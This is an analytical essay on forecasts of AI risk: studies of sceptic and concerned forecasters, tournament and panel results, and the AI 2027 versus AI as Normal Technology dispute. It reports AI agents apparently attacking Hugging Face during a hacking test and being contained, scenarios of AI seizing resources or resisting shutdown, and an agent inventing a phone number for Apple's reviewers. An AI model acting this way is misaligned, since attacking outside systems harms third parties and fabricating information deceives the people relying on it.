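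The sceptics also wanted to see demonstrations, such as an AI swinging an election on its own initiative or a developer shutting a system down because it had seized money or computing power. The concerned camp cared more about progress in alignment, including theoretical progress that would not persuade the median sceptic.

Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each camp would not change their forecast if the US government required tests of AI systems before release, or if US economic growth averaged 4%. Many participants did not find 4% very surprising compared with earlier decades, and many saw no clear link between growth and AI risk.

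Explosive growth mattered more to the concerned camp, but its members disagreed about how it would affect the risk. The organisers asked how likely it was that world output would rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a year by 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned camp and 2% in the sceptical camp. Across both camps, ten people said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower their estimate, and four said it would make no difference.

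An economic boom driven by AI would widen the gap between the risk estimates of Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned camp, from about 20 percentage points to 59. Vincent thought that AI able to transform the economy would have much in common with AI able to destroy the world, so a boom would raise Vincent's estimate from 30% to 60%. Stella pointed out that the rules excluded production by AI outside human control. Growth would therefore mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems, and Stella's estimate would fall from about 10% to 1%.

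### Agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation was that the camps had different long-run expectations, but the organisers found unexpected agreement here. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned camp 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and very low well-being caused by AI.

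| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned camp gave a bad outcome a 40% chance and the sceptics gave it 30%. They disagreed mainly about timing. The median forecast for the year in which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected long delays before powerful AI could do the last, hardest tasks or act in the physical world, and they thought people might choose not to deploy it.

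This is real common ground, but there is less of it than the totals suggest, because the camps reached them by adding up different things. For extinction that an AI causes intentionally before 2100, their medians were 12% and about 0.02%. Nobody will be able to score the thousand-year forecasts, and someone who expects the danger in 2045 will want very different policies from someone who expects it in 2450. Still, "sceptic" is a misleading label for someone who sees a 30% chance that AI will do enormous harm. Several sceptics said they found even their own low estimates for this century worryingly high.

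### What each camp counts as evidence

That leaves the fourth explanation, that the camps disagree about how to reason as well as about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, and the concerned camp from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something much cleverer than they are.

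Teshi, a concerned participant, said the two camps start from different defaults. The sceptics list the things that must go wrong and multiply their probabilities. If extinction takes five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%. The concerned camp does the same arithmetic with the things that must go right, so if survival takes five such steps, the risk is about 97%. No one could learn from a single observation by 2030 which list to start from.

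Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this amounts to a difference in worldview. One objected that the concerned camp may trust long theoretical arguments only when they are about AI, which could be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record supports the opposite view. Researchers could test the first objection by asking the same people to judge long theoretical arguments about other subjects, and Rosenberg and colleagues list a study of this kind among those they would like to see.

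Another comment was harsher on the concerned camp. The commenter wrote that if an argument fails to move clever people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign it is not good enough, especially when its supporters would be among the most important people in history if it were true. This is a fair reason for the concerned camp to doubt itself. But superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political questions that resolved within two years, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades.

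Of the four explanations, different expectations about the long run have the most direct support, because participants stated them as numbers. The worldview explanation fits what participants wrote, but it rests on the organisers' reading of the discussions. The two may be hard to separate, since someone who thinks the world changes slowly will expect AI to take over later.

### Objections to the sample and the questions

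With eleven people in each camp, one unusual person can change a median. The organisers tested their rankings by drawing many simulated groups, perhaps thousands, from the real participants and checking how often the order stayed the same.

The concerned camp's top questions kept their ranks across the draws. The sceptics' top question ranked above each of the others in only about three quarters of the draws, and the order of most of their lower-ranked questions was largely noise.

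The organisers also chose people for their extreme views. The lowest starting forecast in the concerned camp was 4% and the highest among the sceptics was 3%, while the median AI expert in the earlier tournament had put extinction at 3%. This is reasonable in a study of why people disagree, but the results therefore don't show how common either view is. The camps also differed in profession, so nobody can tell whether a superforecaster's doubts about theory come from training, temperament or knowledge of AI. People picked for extreme views often give milder answers when asked again, so even the small convergence in the study may have happened without persuasion.

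A more serious problem is that people may not know how they would react to events. The organisers asked twice about a pair of AI disasters, the second larger than the first. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk after such disasters was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, so disasters that had seemed alarming now seemed mildly reassuring. Concerned participants also said new AI policies would barely change their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers had started to pay attention.

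The wording also caused trouble, because two people can answer the same question differently if they imagine different events. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system that fights off a government's attempt to shut it down, while a sceptic pictures a laboratory exercise that only technically meets the question's conditions. The sceptic Eve thought safety organisations had strong incentives to conclude that a model had technically met the conditions of the METR question.

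Ume, in the concerned camp, read that question in another way. Ume argued that no sensible person would run such a test on a dangerous system, so a positive result would probably mean that the system was friendly. That result would cut Ume's estimate of the risk from 60% to 3% and raise the sceptic Kim's from 0.02% to 5%, leaving Kim's estimate two percentage points higher than Ume's. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that better wording would reduce this problem but not remove it.

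### The 2030 questions so far

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, so few can resolve as no before then, but some can resolve as yes at any time. Events in 2026 have come close to resolving at least two of them as yes.

One question is whether a developer will try to disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, describes an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that July. OpenAI had concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and had moved to contain them. Whether this counts depends on whether containing agents is the same as disabling a system, and on how far agents in a hacking test were acting on their own initiative when they attacked an outside company. If it does, the camps' answers from 2023 imply a median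 risk of 0.2% for the sceptics and 30% for the concerned camp, further apart than at the end of the study.

The METR question asks for more than a break-in, since an evaluator would have to find all three abilities in realistic conditions.

The other question that events may have settled is whether AI will solve one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. One of these concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) covers later work by the model behind OpenAI's claim about those equations. If that claim amounts to a full solution and survives checking, the answer is yes. In 2023 the sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned camp 10%. By their own answers, a yes would put the sceptics' median estimate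 of AI risk at 0.12% and the concerned camp's at 20%, the same as when the study ended.

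## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels after the answers came in

Most of the sceptics in the 2023 study had already argued about AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a much larger contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics. Some of the tournament's questions now have answers. Avital Morris, in a post written with the institute, reports that the organisers had expected debate to bring participants to similar probabilities.

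### Paying people to persuade each other

In the recruiting notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers offered $2,000 to $10,000 for at least three hours' work a week over three to four months, with the amount depending on engagement and accuracy. They asked for explanations that would change other people's views "in the right direction", and gave prizes for good rationales. The tournament had four stages, and participants forecast first alone and then in teams.

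Forecasters in 2022 could not be paid for being right about 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and was also scored on how accurately she predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a 2022 design paper, proposed new kinds of tournament for debates that stall "because we lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims". Reciprocal scoring rewards participants for understanding their opponents, but they could earn that reward without changing their own forecasts.

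Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the final medians.

| Risk from AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 0.38% | 3% |

Morris says participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning on the questions that divided them most, including this one. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise found that neither side had materially moved the other. They say this would be puzzling if participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if people seek evidence that confirms their views when the risk of an embarrassing result is remote. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how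 worried everyone else was.

The first of those findings is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it is far more capable will also give ordinary forecasts for the near future and alarming ones for later. The misjudgment of other people's views is harder to explain without bias.

Some participants blamed the format. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who thought the organisers had spread the attempts at persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. His main success was with someone who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causes. He referred that person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

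Others, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, complained that feedback often took more than a week and that their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. The complaints are reasonable, but the camps in the 2023 study also stayed far apart, even though it used one-to-one calls and covered a single topic.

Alexander had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%. After reading the results, he lowered his estimate to 20–25%, the lowest he could bring himself to believe. He joked that the experts and superforecasters had refused to defer to each other, which set a good example for anyone who refused to defer to them.

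### The first answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students.

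| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The last column gives the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour. The four questions are not independent, since whatever made language models better at MATH probably helped at the Olympiad too. The combined evidence is therefore weaker than the product of the ratios, about 65, and may be closer to the 3.7 from the Olympiad alone.

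The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. On these questions, the specialists expected more progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. A sceptic could therefore attribute the AI result to enthusiasm as easily as to insight.

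Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, with no significant difference between the best and the worst. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change would have missed all four AI results.

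The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, so people who can't persuade each other can still produce a better forecast as a group than most of them would alone.

### When neither camp wins

The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would help show whose long-term forecasts deserved trust. But the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give high or low estimates of risk.

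Suppose a reader in 2022 gave equal weight to the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, for an average of about 1.7%. If skill at forecasting benchmarks carried over fully to extinction, she could apply even the exaggerated ratio of 65, which would move her to nearly 3%. If the two skills were unrelated, she would stay at 1.7%. The correlations favour staying at 1.7%, but they come from questions that mix AI with hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and someone could be poor at forecasting hydrogen prices and good at forecasting AI.

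A more serious problem is that few of the questions were cruxes. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups made nearly the same forecasts of AI scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY by 2030. Morris notes that if the people most and least worried about 2100 expect the same results in 2030, those results cannot show who is right about 2100. Both camps predicted them equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

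A result that surprises both camps can move them in the same direction, which is called parallel updating. Someone worried about AI may conclude that the danger is arriving sooner, and a sceptic may raise his own estimate a little. The sceptic may instead observe that AI won a gold medal without hurting anyone. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after GPT-4 had appeared, most of them kept their forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that over roughly the same period, Metaculus forecasters raised their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15%. They had been more worried than the tournament's superforecasters from the start, so the gap between the two groups probably grew.

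One of the questions due in 2030 does divide the groups, namely whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result favours the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it favours the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. The superforecasters could therefore turn out to be right after eight years and still have almost no evidence to persuade an opponent.

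### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The tournament's participants were mostly too cautious in their forecasts of AI progress. A survey that closed around the start of 2025 drew 421 people who were inclined to expect faster progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed how accurate their forecasts were. Half of the respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

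| | At the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
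| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. A year of results again did not show which group forecast better. Their overall accuracy was about the same, and the slight advantage of those who expected the machines later could easily be chance.

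Epoch AI's review explains why that might be. People can expect a long wait for human-level AI because they think progress on benchmarks will be slow, or because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of the ability to do useful work. Eli Lifland expects AGI within years and Ege Erdil expects it to take decades. According to the review, they differ mainly over what benchmark results mean, so a high score on FrontierMath would not change Erdil's view.

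The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models become more impressive as fast as the first camp predicts, but more useful only as fast as the second predicts. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure for revenue, when the true one was about $6.4bn. But even someone who knew the true figure and expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2bn, well below the actual result. The most bullish forecasters therefore underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

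A forecast can also miss because the test is flawed. The reviewer doubted that errors in SWE-bench Verified explained why scores had stopped near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those audited had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a good programmer might have struggled to score much above 84%. The forecasters' prediction of 88% may have missed more because of these flaws than because they misjudged AI.

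### What the panel means by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public in repeated waves over three years. LEAP's best-known result comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

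Both dates assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Experts and superforecasters gave this an 80% chance. On that assumption, the experts' answers put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Someone who held all the experts' median views would therefore give AGI an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching even odds in about 2057.

The definition of AGI is also demanding. The AI must outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Other definitions give very different dates, even on the same website. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", about four years apart. Both dates differ from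 the panel's by 15 years or more because of some mixture of different definitions, different forecasters and the panel's condition, and nobody knows how much each contributes.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five types of expert forecast, reports that every group had shifted its estimates to earlier dates in recent years. The groups may have shifted in parallel, without getting closer to agreement. Metaculus's 2026 figures could show convergence with another group only if compared with previous forecasts from both groups for the same events.

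The experts on the panel also disagree more than its medians suggest. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. They also found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. The experts' and superforecasters' median dates are three years apart, so the widest gap may now be between both groups and the people building the systems.

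Some experts believe that AI systems will improve AI so quickly that its abilities grow explosively. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the panel's fourth wave, in which participants made forecasts related to this idea. The experts expect that by 2030, AI will complete tasks on METR's benchmark that take a person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. Whether it does so by then will be an early check on the panel's judgment.

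### Agreement about dates and agreement about risk

Two camps could agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree about whether it will kill people. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070 and forecast the chance of extinction. Hadshar gives their answers beside their own earlier forecasts.

| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
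|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

If the dispute had been about dates, the assumption should have removed it. The gap grew from about 1.8 to 5 percentage points, although it shrank in odds from a factor of nine to about six. Most of the disagreement remained by either measure, but the comparison is rough because the follow-up question did not require AI to be the cause.

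The last row covers another century, and the factor falls to about 2.4. The superforecasters place two thirds of their estimated risk after 2100, while the experts place only a seventh of theirs there. Similarly, sceptics in the 2023 study expected much of the harm to come centuries later. The superforecasters seem to disagree with the experts more about how quickly danger would follow powerful AI than about whether powerful AI is dangerous.

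Camps can also agree about policy while disagreeing about risk. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats facing humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they may have favored AI because they thought AI risk had received too little money.

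More recent questions about harm have produced limited agreement. In the panel's survey of May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters both thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050. Such an event could fall far short of extinction, so people who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in five could both agree that one is likely. Their shared answer is therefore no sign that the two groups have settled their old dispute.

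### Changing panels and borrowed opinions

A group's median forecast can move even if no one in it changes their mind. Suppose five forecasters expect AGI in 2032, 2038, 2050, 2060 and 2070. Their median is 2050, but if the two most sceptical leave, it becomes 2038.

Losses on that scale do occur. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement said that 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out of the tournament, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

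The newer panel is larger, but its balance of experts can shift just as easily. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 97 from policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. If economists and computer scientists hold different views, the result could change because fewer of either group responded. To measure whether people changed their minds, a panel has to ask the same people the same question twice. LEAP first repeated an earlier question in its eighth wave, almost a year after the panel began.

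The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more than who is on the panel. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less. Another commenter replied that this doesn't settle how much less, which matters because experts and superforecasters disagree by a factor of only about eight.

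Some questions ask people to predict each other's answers. One LEAP question described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of panelists would pick each as the closest match. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), objected that even the slowest scenario described AGI or something close to it. Critics also noticed that the Forecasting Research Institute had reported the answers as if they were probabilities. The institute then corrected the text, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

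Two panelists can both answer 25% and mean different things, though a reader would take them to agree. One thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress, which everyone would recognise if it came. The other is certain that progress will be moderate, but thinks a quarter of the panel will call it rapid anyway.

The AGI forecast is similar in that it counts AGI as having arrived when most panelists say it has. Panelists therefore have a reason to think about what their colleagues will believe, and they can read the results of earlier waves. The experts' forecast of 2050 and the superforecasters' forecast of 2047 may be close because both groups weighed the same evidence, or because they looked at each other's numbers.

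The 2022 tournament counts somewhat against the second explanation. Its participants stood to earn money by understanding one another's views well, yet the gap between them was almost as wide after four months of study as before. However, moving a date by a few years is easier for a forecaster than giving up a belief about whether humanity will survive. LEAP could test for copying by having randomly chosen members answer before they see the previous wave's results, then comparing their dates with everyone else's.

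## The dispute between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology, both published in April 2025, give rival accounts of AI's future. The two groups who wrote them have argued under their own names, and members of both have worked together to find a question that would show who is right. Members of panels and tournaments, by contrast, mostly answer questions that somebody else wrote.

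*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, the blogger who won the bet on AI pictures. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario is the sequel to a forecast Kokotajlo wrote before he worked at OpenAI. In the story, a company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that take over its coding and then its research. During 2027, these systems produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

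*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, came out two weeks after *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal technologies, so the word "normal" doesn't mean that they expect little to change.

### What sets the pace

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the transcript of a July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan describes four stages between an invention and its effects. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws adapt. He thinks the last stage takes decades, however capable the models become. Factory owners, for example, gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric power. It took them 40 years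 to work out that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line.

The same reasoning applies within a single job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. If AI made that third instantaneous and changed nothing else, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast.

AI 2027 accepts that such bottlenecks matter today, but expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI can do all of AI research, because each generation of systems would then help build a better one. The two sides disagree about this process, called recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor think the slowest steps lie outside the laboratory, where a better-designed AI can't remove them. A new drug, for example, still needs clinical trials that often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

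### A search for a near-term disagreement

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The participants looked for events in the next few years on which the two sides strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. That November, Carlini and five authors from the two camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk.

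The two camps' agreement depends on their definition of "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. The AI 2027 authors agree that AI will be a normal technology until roughly that point. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.

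Both sides also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 side agreed "only barely". Both supported several of the same policies, including independent audits of AI companies and a ban on letting today's AI control critical systems.

The two camps hold very different views of the 2030s but nearly the same view of the next three years, so they have no decisive test until they disagree about something that is about to happen.

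### The shared predictions so far

Four of the joint forecasts are specific enough to compare with events up to early October 2026, although none falls due before 2027.

The authors thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might outscore the best humans on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and on all three versions of ARC-AGI. This forecast is on track. AI had passed human experts on RE-Bench by the end of 2025. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored about 0.5% or less. Six months later, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reported that the model scored 62.7%, or 99.9% in a setup that used features designed by OpenAI.

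The authors were much less confident about everyday tasks. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient time but wouldn't book a flight to London by accident. Narayanan's team compared models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability, which includes getting the same task right every time, rose by only five or ten percentage points. That fits the forecast, but almost any result would, because the authors didn't say that success would surprise them.

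The forecast that looks most likely to fail is that in early 2029 AI systems "will not be able to independently discover new science". In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told *The New York Times* that it had studied the enzyme system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

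Whether the forecast has failed depends on whether mathematics counts as science and how much help an AI can have before its discovery is no longer independent. The joint essay does not settle either question. If the forecast has failed, both camps were wrong, and it failed more than two years before its deadline.

Finally, the authors expected the world of early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found no widespread displacement of American workers, but they did find that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is a real change for young programmers, but the economy is still far from transformed.

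### Why fast progress on benchmarks settled so little

A result that both camps expected favours neither, as with the benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament. Even if AI 2027 had put the probability of a rapid rise in scores at 90% and AI as Normal Technology had put it at 75%, a reader who had thought the two views equally likely would move only to 55% in favour of AI 2027 after seeing that rise.

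The camps also disagree about what benchmark scores show. Narayanan and Kapoor think most benchmarks measure the underlying ability badly, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. AI 2027 acknowledges a gap between scores and usefulness but treats it as smaller, and it uses a few tests, including RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. The same year of results could therefore move the AI 2027 dates earlier without changing Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast.

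In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor had already told readers disappointed by GPT-5 in September 2025 that a weak release was no reason to adopt their view, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to reject it. They were discouraging potential supporters, so it would be unfair to call this an excuse for later good results from AI.

### What each side has said would count against it

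Strong AGI within a decade would most clearly refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view. According to the Asterisk essay, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful" in a world where that happens. In the newsletter, they also accepted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong about nearly everything at once.

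*AI as Normal Technology* also predicts, more narrowly, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, reported that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity costs donors money, but many donors would deny that it was against their interests, so the result counts more clearly against the spirit of the persuasion prediction than against its wording.

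The AI 2027 camp has published more numbers. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, lists what the scenario implies for 2026. The leading company would have annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast and, 80% of the time, complete coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that even these indicators would show by the end of 2026 whether an explosion in AI progress would begin in 2027. They also set no level for the indicators at which they would give up the scenario.

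Recursive self-improvement seems central to the dispute, though it matters to the two sides in different ways. If AI companies try for many years and fail to achieve it, the acceleration that AI 2027 predicts will lack its main cause. If the companies succeed, Narayanan and Kapoor will become less confident, but they can still predict that obstacles outside the laboratory will slow its effects.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

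Most of the evidence comes from the companies that say they are automating their own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings behind this estimate.

The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure acceleration. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, the whole would take 74% as long as before, which is only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require AI to remove half of the total time. Claude does help people with the rest, so this is only a rough guide. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), was also unimpressed by the industry's evidence and read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

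In its August 2026 timelines update, the AI Futures Project uses a more direct measure, which is how much faster engineers write code with AI than without it. The project uses this measure to forecast when AI will reach the *automated coder* milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest model assumes that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that engineers now work twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that the milestone needs a speed-up of 20.

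The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table keeps his other two estimates and changes only the speed-up in August 2026.

| Speed-up today | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Lower end of METR's study | April 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey of its staff | September 2027 |

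Different estimates of how useful AI is today shift the forecast date by more than two and a half years. METR thinks its own figure is too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that might not let them use it. AI Futures acknowledges that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

The growth rate is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, its speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of its coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Some of the rise may come from changes in who answered and how Anthropic averaged their replies. Kokotajlo is more cautious, using five months rather than the two months that the raw figures imply.

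### CRUX and the rejected papers

Narayanan and Kapoor helped found CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that tests AI agents on long, realistic tasks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate or understate ability. Developers can train for any task precise enough to score automatically, which may inflate scores, while an agent may score low because of an incidental obstacle such as a CAPTCHA. In CRUX, people can remove such obstacles, and researchers then study the agent's logs in detail.

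In its first experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. Writing the app cost $25 in computing. Nearly all of the remaining cost, about $975, came from repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved the app.

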